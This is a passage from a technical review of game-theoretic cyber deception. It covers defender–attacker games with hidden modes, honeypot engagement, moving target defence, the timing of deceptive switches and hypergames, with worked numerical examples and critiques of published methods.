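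x + 2 · min(x, 1/2 − x).

The total is largest when x is 1/4, where it equals 0.75. This corresponds to the two-day plan given earlier, tossing a coin on the first day and using the secret on the second. Using the secret at once means setting x to 1/2, which gives a total of 0.5.

The same substitution works for any number of stages, and the solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The dual linear program gives the attacker's strategy. It has no variables for how the attacker's belief about the mode will change, because only the defender controls the evidence that changes it. The attacker looks for a plan that does well on average over the modes.

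The game's length is the main obstacle, because the program needs separate variables for every possible history. For ten days of the alarm game, the full program covers 349,525 histories and has about 1.7 million variables, and each additional day roughly quadruples both numbers.

Pan and colleagues also assume that the attacker's moves succeed equally often in every mode. A decoy that resists attacks breaks this assumption. But the success rates are known numbers in the program, so a designer could give each mode its own rates and the program would stay linear.

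### Deceiving only where it pays

Pan and colleagues tried the program on a four-by-four grid with two assets and a limit of ten steps. Asset 0 is real with probability 0.2 and asset 1 with probability 0.8. The defender gains 1 each time it adds to the real asset before the attacker reaches either asset, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real one.

If asset 0 is real, the defender makes its first allocation there 71% of the time. If asset 1 is real, it starts with asset 0 16% of the time. An attacker that sees a first allocation to asset 0 raises its belief that asset 0 is real from 0.2 to 0.53. Along the path that Pan and colleagues describe, the defender then keeps adding to asset 0 whichever asset is real, so the attacker's belief stays at [0.53, 0.47] until the attacker reaches a fork.

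| Defender's payoff from the fork | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker heads for asset 0 | −19 | 1 |
| Attacker heads for asset 1 | 4 | −25 |

At a belief of 0.53, the defender loses about 9.6 on average whichever direction the attacker takes, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either. The defender aims for that belief from its first move. When asset 0 is real, the defender sometimes gives its first allocation to the decoy, which keeps the signal ambiguous enough to leave the attacker undecided at the fork.

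Pan and colleagues call this purposeful deception, because it arises only because it raises the defender's payoff. They contrast it with methods that maximise some measure of how misled the attacker is, even if this lowers the defender's payoff. The target belief of 0.53 comes from the payoffs. If the defender lost 50 instead of 25 when the attacker headed for asset 1 and it was real, the attacker would be indifferent at a belief of 0.69, and a defender that aimed for maximum uncertainty would miss that point.

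The defender also uses deception sparingly. Bayes' rule implies that it makes its first allocation to asset 0 in only 27% of games. In the other games, it allocates to asset 1 first, which leaves the attacker 92% sure, and usually correct, that asset 1 is real.

When both sides play optimally, the defender's average payoff is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if the attacker knew which asset was real. Most of this gain comes from the attacker's ignorance rather than from clever allocation. An attacker that ignored the allocations and always attacked asset 1 would limit the defender to −16, so studying the defender's behaviour gains the attacker only 0.68.

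### Replacing the history with a belief

An intrusion can last for months, and no program can list every history of that length. One-sided partially observable stochastic games avoid the need for such a list. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) defines them as zero-sum games with infinitely many stages, in which later payoffs count for less. One player sees everything except the move its opponent is about to make, while the other sees only part of what happens.

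The informed player sees everything its opponent has seen, so it can work out the opponent's belief exactly. The value of the game then depends only on that belief. When both sides have private information, each must also form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Horák notes in *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* that an early exact method for such games could handle only about four stages, even in trivial cases. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues have since given a method for the general zero-sum case, in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022), that provably gets as close to the solution as required in finite time.

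The value function V(b) gives the value of the game at each belief b, and its shape makes the calculation possible. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Horák and Bošanský, 2016) studies a pursuer that cannot see the evader. If the pursuer fixes its strategy, the evader picks its best reply for each starting position. The pursuer's payoff is then an average over those positions, weighted by its belief, so it is a straight line in the belief. At each belief, the pursuer picks the strategy with the highest line, which makes the value function convex.

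With hidden modes, the attacker is the uninformed player and wants the defender's payoff to be low. It picks the lowest line, so the defender's value function is concave, like the envelope cav u. In a single day of the alarm game, the company can earn *p*, the probability of mode A, if the attacker chooses server 1, and 1 − *p* if it chooses server 2. The value is the smaller of the two, which peaks at 1/2 when the two modes are equally likely.

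Heuristic search value iteration tightens an upper and a lower bound on V. For that single day, an attacker that picks a server at random holds the company to 1/2 at every belief, so 1/2 is an upper bound. An attacker that knew the mode would hold it to 0, so 0 is a lower bound. Solving the game at *p* = 1/2 gives exactly 1/2. Because V is concave, the lower bound then rises to the straight lines that join this point to 0 at *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and it meets the upper bound at *p* = 1/2. The bounds still differ at *p* = 1/4, but a company that starts at *p* = 1/2 doesn't need them to agree there.

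In a longer game, the method follows play forward from the prior, towards the beliefs where the bounds are furthest apart. It improves the bounds at the beliefs it visited, then repeats the process until the gap at the prior is small enough. This concentrates the computation on beliefs that players might reach.

Horák tested the method on games with rewards and penalties of up to about 100 and stopped each run when the gap fell to 1. A pursuit game with 143 states took 9 seconds, and one with 1,299 states took 3.5 hours. Larger games did not always take longer, however. A search game with 4,656 states took 27 minutes, while a version with one fewer guard and 964 states took 3.5 hours because the remaining guards were harder to coordinate.

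### Why evicting an intruder at once can backfire

Most of these tests assume, as a worst case, that the defender is the uninformed player. Horák also describes a model, built with Zhu and Bošanský, in which the attacker is uninformed instead. The hidden mode is whether the defender has noticed the attacker.

The network has three layers, with the most valuable systems in the deepest. At each step, the attacker can wait, move one layer deeper, quietly steal data, or do immediate damage, which always gets it thrown out. A detector flags a move deeper with probability 0.2 and a theft with probability 0.1. After a detection, the defender can reconstruct the attack so far and must choose at every step whether to block the attacker, which sends it back to the start, or engage it, for example by feeding it false data. The table shows the defender's loss for each step in layer *i*, with negative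 numbers for gains.

| Attacker's action | Not noticed | Noticed and engaged | Noticed and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move deeper | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Steal data | 15*i* | −2 | 0 |
| Do immediate damage | 25*i* | 25*i* | 0 |

If the defender always blocks an attacker as soon as it notices one, an attacker that is still inside knows that it had not been noticed one step earlier. While it steals data, its belief that the defender has noticed it stays at about 10%, so it can keep stealing real data, and the defender loses up to 45 a step. Blocking prevents every loss in the step when it happens, but the attacker then starts again.

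Always engaging fails for the opposite reason. After seven thefts, it is more likely than not that someone has noticed the attacker. The attacker concludes that its stolen data are probably worthless and does immediate damage instead. Engaging cannot prevent this damage, and the defender loses 75 if it happens in the deepest layer.

The best policy mixes blocking a noticed attacker with engaging it, which means letting it remain. This keeps the attacker's estimate of the probability that it has been noticed at about 0.497. The attacker then still finds theft worth attempting, although about half of its attempts yield nothing useful. By Bayes' rule, the estimate stays at that level during theft if the defender lets a noticed attacker remain with a probability of about 0.8 at each step. In Horák's simulations, the defender blocked the attacker an average of 4.6 steps after the first alert.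 The defender engages more readily in the deeper layers, where the attacker is close to its goal and worries less about a trap.

This policy reduces the defender's expected long-run loss to 282, compared with 429 for blocking at once. The delay also gives the company time to find out whether an alert concerns a real intruder before it risks locking out a legitimate user.

The size of the benefit depends on assumptions that favour engaging. In the model, engaging makes every theft harmless, and a blocked attacker can return immediately. If some of the stolen data were real, or if blocking kept the attacker out for weeks, blocking at once would do better than it does here. Horák also took the losses and detection rates from discussions with an expert, not from measurements.

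Ahmadi, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2018), in *The Partially Observable Games We Play for Cyber Deception*, solved larger versions of the same network by limiting the attacker's memory. They first computed several strong strategies for such an attacker, then a defence that holds up against all of them. But their defender picks one fixed action in each state, so it cannot mix engaging with blocking as Horák's solution requires.

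### How noise protects a secret

So far the attacker has mostly seen the defender's actions, or their results, clearly. *Dynamic Deception* (Anderson and Smith, 2013) analyzes what happens when the attacker's observations are noisy. In one example, an army prepares to invade at one of two places, only one of which suits its forces. The other side sees the preparations through random noise, and the timing of the invasion depends on the weather.

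In their zero-sum game, the value u of acting as if the mode were unknown is 0 at every belief. If the uninformed side saw every action clearly and the game went on for ever, the secret would therefore be worth nothing. Noise and impatience give it a value, and a single number sums up their effect:

ψ = rσ² / M².

Here σ is the size of the noise, M is how strongly the informed player can act, and r combines its interest rate with the chance that the game ends in any period. When ψ is at least 1, the informed player uses its knowledge as fully as it would in a game played only once. When ψ is below 1, it holds back in both modes over a middle range of beliefs.

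The table applies their formulas to a defender that chooses between two actions (M = 1). The contest starts at even odds and has a 5% chance of ending each day. The payoff is a share of what the defender would earn if the attacker learned nothing from the defender's actions.

| Noise σ | ψ | Defender's payoff | Beliefs at which it holds back in both modes | Typical daily change in the attacker's belief at even odds |
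|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 13% | 0.002 to 0.998 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.14 to 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 46% | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 68% | none | 0.06 |

Doubling the noise from 1 to 2 doubles the payoff, but the attacker learns just as fast because the defender uses the extra noise to act more openly on what it knows. Once ψ passes 1, here at a noise level of about 4.5, the defender is already acting as openly as it can. Any further noise slows the attacker's learning, so the mode stays hidden longer.

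Even a well-hidden secret loses most of its value over time. Anderson and Smith calculate that if there is no limit on how strongly the informed player can act, 99% of the secret's value is gone after a little more than 1.5/r, where r is the rate at which the game ends. If the game has a 5% chance of ending each day, that is about a month.

More noise always helps the defender on average over the modes, but it can hurt in one of them. Once the attacker is nearly sure of the true mode, extra noise makes it favour the best reply to that mode even more. The defender also has to use the same amount of noise in every mode, because an observer in the model can measure the noise level exactly, and a different level in each mode would reveal the mode at once. A company that adds random delays or false traffic to its honeypots should therefore do the same on its production servers.

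### Choosing a method and checking its answer

Larger networks require approximation. If an attacker may control any subset of 20 machines, there are more than a million possible states, and a belief needs a probability for each. Horák's compact version keeps only 20 numbers, the probability that each machine is compromised. The defender is the uninformed player in that model, and the value computed this way never overstates what the defender can achieve. If the attacker were the uninformed player, the same method would understate what the attacker can achieve and make the defence look better than it is.

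In *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation*, Hammar and Alpcan instead group similar beliefs and compute one value for each group. In small games, their method took 33 seconds on average to get within 10 of the true value, while heuristic search took 162 seconds but was more accurate in the end. An error of 10 is large, since the true value in their simplest test game ranges only from about −24 to −16.

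| Method | What it guarantees | Size reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' linear program | Exact equilibrium | 16 positions, 2 assets, 10 steps |
| Heuristic search value iteration | Value lies between two known bounds | Up to 4,656 states |
| Anderson and Smith's formulas | Exact equilibrium | 2 modes, 2 actions |
| Horák's compact beliefs | Limit on one side only | 20 or more machines |
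| Hammar and Alpcan's grouped beliefs | Error bound that shrinks with finer groups | 500 components |

The linear program is best for short contests with two or three modes, and heuristic search is best for longer contests with up to a few thousand states. The gap remaining in the heuristic search shows how far off its answer could be. Hammar and Alpcan's error bound is much looser. It equals the largest difference in value within any group of beliefs, divided by 1 − γ. With their discount factor γ of 0.99, a difference of only 0.1 allows an error of 10.

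Testing a policy against a single attacker can hide serious faults. In Pan and colleagues' grid game, a defender that always adds to the real asset scores −16.68 against the equilibrium attacker, the same as the best policy. A defender that adds only to the decoy scores −16.88, only slightly worse. But the first defender's opening allocation reveals which asset is real, and an attacker that notices this can push the defender's payoff down to −20.6.

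The better test is to hold the defender's policy fixed and compute the attacker's best reply, which gives the value the policy guarantees. Holding an attacker's strategy fixed and computing the defender's best reply gives a ceiling on what any policy could achieve. In the grid game, two crude strategies are enough to bound the value. The defender guarantees −20.6 by always adding to the real asset, and the attacker limits the defender to at most −16 by always heading for asset 1. If a program reported a value outside that range, the designer would know something was wrong.

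Hammar and Alpcan used the gap between two such best replies to check their 500-component game, which was too large to solve exactly. They had to find the replies by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A weak learner can miss the best attack and make a poor policy look safe, so the designer should run several different learners and judge the policy by the most damaging reply any of them finds.

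## Deciding when to change the mode

Careful play slows the attacker's learning, but an attacker that stays long enough will usually work out the mode. The defender can then change the mode, which is the idea behind moving target defence. It can do this repeatedly at random, or save a few changes for when they help most.

### Rotating at random

Suppose a company can run its website on build A or build B. One exploit works only on A and causes a loss of 8, and another works only on B and causes a loss of 4. The attacker gains what the company loses. The attacker knows how often each build runs but not which one is running now, and has time to prepare only one exploit.

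If the company runs A with probability *x*, the attacker averages 8*x* with the first exploit and 4(1 − *x*) with the second. The two are equal when *x* is one third, and the company then loses 2.67 on average. If it ran each build half the time, it would lose 4, which is no better than always running B.

Changing builds usually costs something too. A company that picks its build at random each day, choosing A with probability one third, changes builds on average four days in nine. This random choice is worthwhile if each change costs less than 3. If a change costs more, the company should leave B running.

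The best mix also depends on what attackers can do. If half of them have only the exploit for A and half have only the one for B, the company should always run B. Half of its attackers can then do nothing, and it loses 2 on average. If some attackers have both exploits and the rest are split evenly between the two, rotating is better than always running B only when more than a third of all attackers have both.

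*A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2017) applies this kind of model to a working web application.

| Part of the model | In the web application |
|---|---|
| Configurations | PHP or Python code with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database, four in all |
| Attacks | 287 published vulnerabilities, plus the option of not attacking |
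| Attacker types | Script kiddie (15% of attackers, 34 attacks), database hacker (35%, 269 attacks), mainstream hacker (50%, 48 attacks) |
| Payoffs | If the attack works on the current configuration, the defender loses the flaw's impact score and the attacker gains a score that also reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit. Otherwise both get 0 |
| Switching costs | 2 to change the language, 5 or 6 to change the database, 9 or 10 to change both |

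An attacker type can use an attack if it knows one of the affected technologies and has enough skill for that flaw. The defender commits to a probability *x*ᵢ for each configuration *i*. Each type of attacker learns these probabilities and picks its best attack. The defender then maximises

average reward − α · Σ Kᵢⱼ · *x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ, summed over all configurations *i* and *j*.

Here Kᵢⱼ is the cost of moving from *i* to *j*, and α is the weight the defender gives to such costs. The chance of that move is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, because each draw is independent of the one before.

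The best mix uses each of the two PostgreSQL configurations half the time and never uses MySQL, which is vulnerable to the attackers' strongest attacks. It loses 3.25 per period, compared with 5 for an equal rotation of all four configurations, and its average switching cost is 1 instead of 4.25. The mix still performed well when Sengupta and colleagues changed the shares of database and mainstream hackers, but it did substantially worse than the best alternative if they had underestimated the share of script kiddies.

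To make the problem easier to solve, the program replaces each product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ with an approximation, which can lead to a worse mix. When Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of moving between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10, the program's solution changed from the original mix to equal rotation for values of α from 0.4 to 1.2. By exact calculation, the original mix has a lower switching cost, at 5 per period compared with 5.25 for equal rotation, and loses less to attacks. With only a few configurations, a designer can check the exact cost of any mix by hand.

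Once the application is running, the defender can solve the problem again each period using only the cost of switching from the current configuration, which removes the need for the approximation. But the odds for the next period then depend on the current configuration, so an attacker that discovers it can better guess what will run next.

### When rotation fails

Rotation does not protect against a flaw that every configuration shares. If a third exploit works on both builds of the website and causes the company a loss of 3, rotation can only reduce the loss from 4 to 3. If the shared exploit causes a loss of 4 or more, rotation has no benefit. Patching may therefore matter as much as the choice of mix. In the web application, with α at 0.2, the best mix scores about −3.45 including switching costs. Fixing the most damaging flaw raises this to −2.44.

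The attacker's speed also matters. An attacker that can scan the website, identify the build and strike before the next change always uses the right exploit. Against such an attacker, a company loses 5.33 on average if it rotates, but only 4 if it leaves B running. Rotating between these builds reduces the average loss only if fewer than half of attacks are that fast.

Sengupta and colleagues warn that if a system changes configuration whenever it detects a probe, a clever attacker could keep sending probes until the system moves to a configuration that suits the attacker. A schedule that ignores the attacker's behaviour avoids this problem.

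### How change renews a secret

Rotation also affects how freely the defender can act on what it knows. In the silent alarm game, a company whose alarm never moves averages only 1/4 a day over a long game, because sending the analyst to the right server reveals where the alarm is. In *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information*, Renault proved that a class of games in which the mode keeps changing has a long-run value. In these games, tomorrow's mode depends on today's through fixed odds that both sides know, but only the defender sees the mode each day. As before, the attacker sees the defender's actions but not the payoffs.

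If the company tosses a coin every night to decide where to put the alarm, knowing today's position doesn't help predict tomorrow's. The analyst can therefore watch the right server every day, and the company averages 1/2, the same as in a one-day game.

If the alarm changes servers every night without fail, an attacker that once learns where it is can work out its position from then on. The secret is then no more useful to the defender than if the alarm never moved. Moving the alarm renews the secret only if the attacker is unsure whether it has moved.

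Between these extremes, how fast the attacker's knowledge fades depends on how likely the mode is to change. Suppose the alarm stays put each night with probability two thirds. If an attacker knows its position today and learns nothing new, it will be 67% sure of the position tomorrow, 56% sure after two days and 52% sure after three. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, worked out the value of this game for several rates of change. When the chance *q* of staying put is between 1/2 and 2/3, the value is *q*/(4*q* − 1).

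| Chance that the alarm stays put each night | Company's average payoff per day |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 |
| 0.667 | 0.4 |
| 0.759 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

The best policy at two thirds reveals the alarm's location on some days and partly hides it on others. On days when the attacker considers both servers equally likely, the analyst watches the server with the alarm, and the company averages 1/2. The attacker then knows where the alarm was, but by the next morning the attacker is only two thirds sure it is still there. If the alarm has moved overnight, the analyst follows it. If it hasn't, the analyst watches it only half the time. This leaves the attacker indifferent between the servers, and the company averages 1/3. Such days make up three fifths of the total, so the overall average is 0.4. The attacker can hold the company to this average by attacking the server that the analyst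 did not watch the day before 80% of the time.

If moving the alarm costs *c* each time, a nightly coin toss earns the company 0.5 − *c*/2 a day, which beats leaving the alarm alone when *c* is below 0.5. Moving the alarm one night in three earns 0.4 − *c*/3. At least one of the other two policies earns more than that whatever *c* is, so the company should move the alarm often or not at all.

Renault shows that when the mode changes, the defender can freely use short-lived information, because whatever the attacker learns from it will soon be out of date. The defender only has to limit its use of information that stays relevant. For example, a company might move its honeypots every night but have a fixed budget that determines whether it runs one or five. It can safely reveal where a honeypot was yesterday, but should be careful with anything that reveals how many there are.

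Renault remarks that the value of the game stays the same if the defender knows the whole sequence of modes in advance. A company therefore gains nothing by drawing up its rotation schedule for the year, and someone could steal the schedule. Renault also remarks that the value stays the same if the defender cannot see what the attacker does, so this kind of defence doesn't depend on detecting attacks.

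Exact values are hard to find even with two modes. When Renault's paper appeared, nobody could solve the alarm game with a 75% chance of the mode staying the same. *Solving two-state Markov games with incomplete information on one side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2020) gives an algorithm for two modes that finishes in a finite number of steps, but it applies only when the time between stages is very short.

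### Spending a limited number of switches

A defender can put an alarm back on the same server many times, but some deceptions work only once, because an attacker that has found one false banner will distrust the next. Yang and Zhu therefore assume that the defender can use each mode only once. The defender can also switch modes at most M times before the attacker's last stage, K.

Their method is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. At stage K, the defender receives a terminal payoff that depends only on how far the attacker has got. At each earlier stage it compares two numbers:

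Stay = average of [this stage's payoff + value of the next stage, in the same mode with *m* switches left];

Suppose the defender has *m* switches left. For each unused mode, the defender adds this stage's payoff to the value of the next stage, given the new mode and *m* − 1 remaining switches, and takes the average of that sum. The value of switching is the best of these averages.

If the defender has switches left, the value of the current stage is the larger of the values of staying and switching. If it has none left, it has to stay. The results give the defender's best choice for every combination of stage, attacker's position, attacker's belief, current mode, switches left and modes already used.

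In an invented example of the calculation, an attacker stays for five stages. With a false banner, the defender gains 2 in its first stage of use, loses 2 in the second, and loses 4 in each stage after that. With fake data paths, the defender gains 4 and then 2 in the first two stages of use, then loses 1, 3 and 4. The banner is active at the start, and the defender can switch once.

| Stage | Keep the banner for now | Switch to fake data paths |
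|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The defender should switch at stage 3, for a total of 5. Keeping the banner for all five stages would give −12, and using the fake paths throughout would give −2.

Yang and Zhu apply the method to the company network in their case study for visits of 5, 10 or 20 stages with 0, 1 or 2 switches. The terminal payoff is 100 if the attacker is still at the web server, then 50, 10 and 0 for the next three positions, and −100 if it has reached the asset.

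The defender's planned value rises with the number of switches and falls the longer the attacker stays. Using a false banner throughout gives the defender a positive value against short visits, but if the attacker stays for 20 stages, the value is negative in all three fixed modes. One well-timed switch makes the 20-stage value positive, and a second raises it further.

Yang and Zhu also simulated visits of 10 stages, with 200 runs for each strategy. They compared their playbook with fixed modes, switches at a preset stage, and evenly spaced switches.

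| Strategy | Result |
|---|---|
| No deception throughout | Negative total in every run |
| False banner throughout | Negative in more than half the runs |
| Fake data paths throughout | Negative in more than a quarter |
| One switch, to the false banner at stage 3 | Worse than one planned switch |
| One planned switch | Best result with one switch, by moving to fake data paths at stage 1 or 2 |
| Two evenly spaced switches | Worse than two planned switches |
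| Two planned switches | Positive in every run |

Yang and Zhu report that well-timed deception raised the total reward by at least 40% in these simulations. In the introduction to *When to Deceive*, they also report that it made losing the critical asset 25 to 50% less likely than strategies without switching did.

### An attacker that expects the switch

The playbook treats both sides' strategies as fixed. Yang and Zhu first compute those strategies as if the mode never changed, then choose the best times to switch. Their attacker updates its belief about which mode is active but never considers that the mode might have changed since the last stage. In the simulations, both sides recompute their strategies as play goes on, but the attacker's belief update still doesn't account for a possible switch.

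A defender that can switch modes has a large advantage over an attacker that assumes the mode is fixed. For example, an attacker might be 95% sure it faces an ordinary server, where 80% of its attempts succeed, when the defender switches to a decoy, where 30% succeed. If the attacker assumes the mode is fixed, it needs four failures in a row before it is more than 80% sure that it faces the decoy. If it allows for a 20% chance of a switch to the decoy before each attempt, it needs only two.

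The timing of the best single switch suggests that much of the reported gain comes from this advantage. In a 10-stage visit, a system that switches to fake data paths at stage 1 or 2 stays in that mode for at least eight stages, so it is almost the same as one that uses them throughout. The main difference is that the attacker has spent a stage or two learning that there is no deception.

A simple game gives an idea of how much of the defender's advantage could remain. The system starts in a mode the attacker knows, and the defender can switch it once to a second mode, at any time in ten stages. The defender earns 1 for each stage in which the attacker prepares for the wrong mode.

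| What the attacker learns after each stage | It never expects a switch | It expects one at an unknown time | It knows the planned time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| The mode in that stage | 1 | 0.999 | 0 |

If the attacker learns nothing, the defender should toss one coin at the start to decide whether to switch, which makes both modes equally likely in every stage. If the attacker learns the mode after each stage, the defender should toss a coin before every stage until it switches. An attacker that expects the switch is still caught unprepared about once, because it also loses if it prepares for the second mode too early.

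Switching can still help the defender when the attacker expects it, but only if the timing is random. Yang and Zhu's playbook gives one best choice for each situation, so an attacker that knew the starting mode and obtained the playbook could follow every switch.

A better model would make switching one of the defender's hidden actions and have the attacker's belief account for possible switches. The case study is small enough for this. With a known starting mode and up to two switches, the mode has five possible histories. Combined with five positions and 20 stages, this gives 500 states, well below the 4,656 that heuristic search value iteration has handled.

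The defender can also check whether the attacker would notice that its picture of the game is wrong. In *Bayesian hypergame approach to equilibrium stability and robustness in moving target defense*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues look for strategies that are stable in this sense, meaning that each side does what the other expects. Yang and Zhu's switches are not always stable. After a switch, the attacker's success rate changes in a way that would be unlikely if the mode were fixed, so a real attacker might suspect a switch.

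### Rewards that stop when the secret is out

The plan also stops counting the defender's stage rewards once the attacker's belief in the true mode passes the threshold η, for which Yang and Zhu give no value in the case study. In that case study, this omits no losses but can omit large gains. A defence that suits the mode earns 5 a stage even when the attacker has recognised the mode and responds correctly, but the plan counts this as 0.

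The rule can make switching look useful when switching achieves nothing. Suppose a defence earns 5 in each of ten stages whatever the mode, and the attacker recognises each new mode after three stages. The true total is always 50, but the rule would give 15 with no switches, 30 with one and 45 with two.

The rule also counts the loss of secrecy twice. An attacker that recognises the mode chooses a better attack, which already lowers the defender's reward from 10 to 5, and the rule then sets that reward to zero.

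The published numbers show how much this could matter over 20 stages. The table assumes that the attacker knows the mode from the start and that both sides always use the effort that suits that mode.

| Fixed mode | Chance of advancing per stage | Chance of reaching the asset | Average total if stage rewards don't count | Average total if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 0.3 | 89% | −89 | 11 |
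| False banner | 0.2 | 59% | −53 | 47 |
| Fake data paths | 0.1 | 13% | 15 | 115 |

For the first two modes, whether the defender wins or loses depends only on the counting rule. With fake data paths, the defender wins under either rule, although Yang and Zhu report a negative value for that mode too. The difference may arise because their table omits the chance that an unsuitable attack advances against a suitable defence. An attacker would prefer such an attack if that chance were high enough.

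The 10-stage simulations raise a similar doubt. Without deception, the defender's total was negative in every run. Because stage rewards are never negative, the attacker must have reached the critical asset every time. The attacker would reach it in only 35% of runs against a suitable defence, where it advances with probability 0.3, but in 99.9% against an unsuitable one, where the probability is 0.8. The simulated defender therefore seems to have used the wrong defence most of the time, even though the right one earns at least 5 a stage and the wrong one at most 1. If so, the playbook was compared with a weak baseline.

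A designer could separate the effect of switching from that of the counting rule by running the same program with η set to 1, so that every stage counts. Losing the secret would then hurt the defender only by letting the attacker make better choices.

### Losing games that combine into a winning one

Yang and Zhu compare their result with Parrondo's paradox, in which a player can win by alternating between games that each lose. In the standard example, the first game is a coin toss that the player wins 49.5% of the time. In the second, the player wins 9.5% of the time when their capital is a multiple of three and 74.5% otherwise. Either game alone loses money in the long run, but choosing between them at random every round makes money. The first game changes how often the player's capital is a multiple of three, which is when the second game's odds are worst.

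In the case study, too, every fixed mode loses over 20 stages and a combination wins, but the explanation is simpler and involves no paradox. A deception works well at first and then wears off, so a defender that switches in time plays only the good part of each game. In the invented example, the banner and the fake paths both lose over five stages, but the banner breaks even over its first two stages and the fake paths earn 5 over their first three.

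Parrondo's player also doesn't need an opponent who makes mistakes, and can switch without looking at the state of the game. The defender in the case study times its switches carefully, against an attacker that doesn't expect them. Evenly spaced switches would be a closer parallel, but Yang and Zhu found that they did worse than planned ones. The comparison would be stronger if a random rotation that ignored the state of the game won against an attacker that knew the odds of each change.

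Whether a mode counts as losing depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. If every terminal payoff were 100 higher, the strategies would rank the same, but no fixed mode could have a negative value and the paradox would disappear. The reported 40% gain in reward would also shrink. The chance of losing the critical asset doesn't depend on the scale, so it is a better measure of the effect of switching. Yang and Zhu's range of 25 to 50% is a figure of this kind, but their results section gives only values and rewards, not the compromise rates behind it.

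## Designing for an attacker who reasons differently from the model

Most of the policies described so far are designed for an attacker that knows every mode, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. A real attacker may differ in any of these ways. A defender can benefit from correctly predicting an attacker's mistake, but a policy built around that mistake can do badly against an attacker that doesn't make it.

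### Attackers who do not know the whole game

Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) defines a hypergame as a set of games, one for each player. Each game contains the players, actions and preferences that its player believes exist. A hypergame doesn't need a list of possibilities with probabilities, so it can represent an attacker that has never thought of honeypots.

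In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games and none of them knows it, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player knows that they see different games. Trencsenyi and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as an example, with one player who doesn't know that scissors exists. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, this player should always choose paper, which beats rock and draws with itself. An opponent that knows all three moves but is unaware of the mistake plays each a third of the time and averages 0, as in the ordinary game. An opponent that knows about the mistake plays scissors and wins every time. The hidden move therefore helps only a player that knows it is hidden. If the other player actually knows about scissors and expects the trick, it plays rock and the deceiver loses 1.

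An attacker can also be made to worry about traps that don't exist. In *Modeling Deception In Information Security As A Hypergame*, Gutierrez, Almeshekah and colleagues (2016) describe an administrator who plants invoices for deception software that the company never installed, to mislead a dishonest employee. In another of their cases, the employee knows about the real traps but the administrator wrongly thinks otherwise, so the administrator's plan depends on a surprise that won't happen.

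An attacker can hold a mistaken view of the game for a long time. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) points out that players have no reason to revise their views while everyone does what the others expect. A defender can therefore keep an action hidden by not using it, and has to decide when using it is worth the exposure.

### Choosing when to reveal a hidden action

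In *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Shi, Han and Fu (2023) study a zero-sum contest where two players move at the same time and each tries to reach its own goal first. One player, the deceiver, has an action that its opponent doesn't know exists. The deceiver starts with the equilibrium strategy of the game the opponent thinks they are playing, and later switches once to its equilibrium strategy in the true game. It may use the hidden action when it switches or afterward.

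At first the opponent notices nothing and keeps playing the game it thinks it is in. Then it realises something is wrong without knowing what. Eventually it may learn about the deceiver's hidden action and play the true game well. Nobody can predict what the opponent will do while it is confused, so Shi and colleagues assume the worst case for the deceiver. They define the value of deception as the deceiver's payoff in that case, minus the payoff it would have received if the opponent had known about the action from the start.

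The opponent detects the switch by keeping a score *d*, which it updates after every observation:

*d* becomes the larger of 0 and *d* + ln [probability under the new strategy / probability under the old one].

The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, which Shi and colleagues set at 2. The same rule can detect changes of mode. In the constructed example, where an attack step succeeds with probability 0.8 on an ordinary server and 0.3 on a decoy, each failure adds 1.25 to the score and each success subtracts 0.98. Two failures in a row raise the alarm, however many successes came before them. On an ordinary server, this produces a false alarm about once in every 30 attempts.

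Shi and colleagues plan against an opponent that already knows both strategies it has to tell apart and plays the true game perfectly as soon as it raises the alarm. Real opponents should be slower, so the computed value is a lower limit.

One test of the method used a soccer game on a grid of three rows and five columns, in which the hidden action moves the deceiver two cells down. With a certain win worth 100 points, deception added between 0 and 72 points, depending on the starting position. It helped most when the opponent started with the ball. In one position, the opponent thinks it is sure to win by moving left, but the hidden move gives the deceiver an even chance of intercepting the ball. The delay before the opponent noticed the switch was worth up to 47 points. Misjudging the alarm threshold mattered much less, as a plan made for a threshold of 2 lost at most 3.5 points when the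 real threshold was anywhere from 1 to 12.

The possible loss from waiting is also limited, even if the opponent knew about the hidden action all along. The deceiver's opening strategy uses only its other actions, but it still guarantees whatever the deceiver could have guaranteed without the hidden one. The deceiver therefore risks at most what the hidden action would have added in open play.

A defender with several hidden actions can reveal them one at a time. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (2021) models this with a graph that tracks how the opponent's understanding of the game changes during play.

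### What a hidden sensor is worth after discovery

In some cases, using a secret capability gives the defender an advantage only until the attacker can respond. *Reactive Synthesis of Sensor Revealing Strategies in Hypergames on Graphs* (Udupa, Hemida and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender that must steer a system to a goal while an attacker jams its sensors. The attacker doesn't know about one of the sensors until the defender uses it, and then needs some time before it can jam that sensor.

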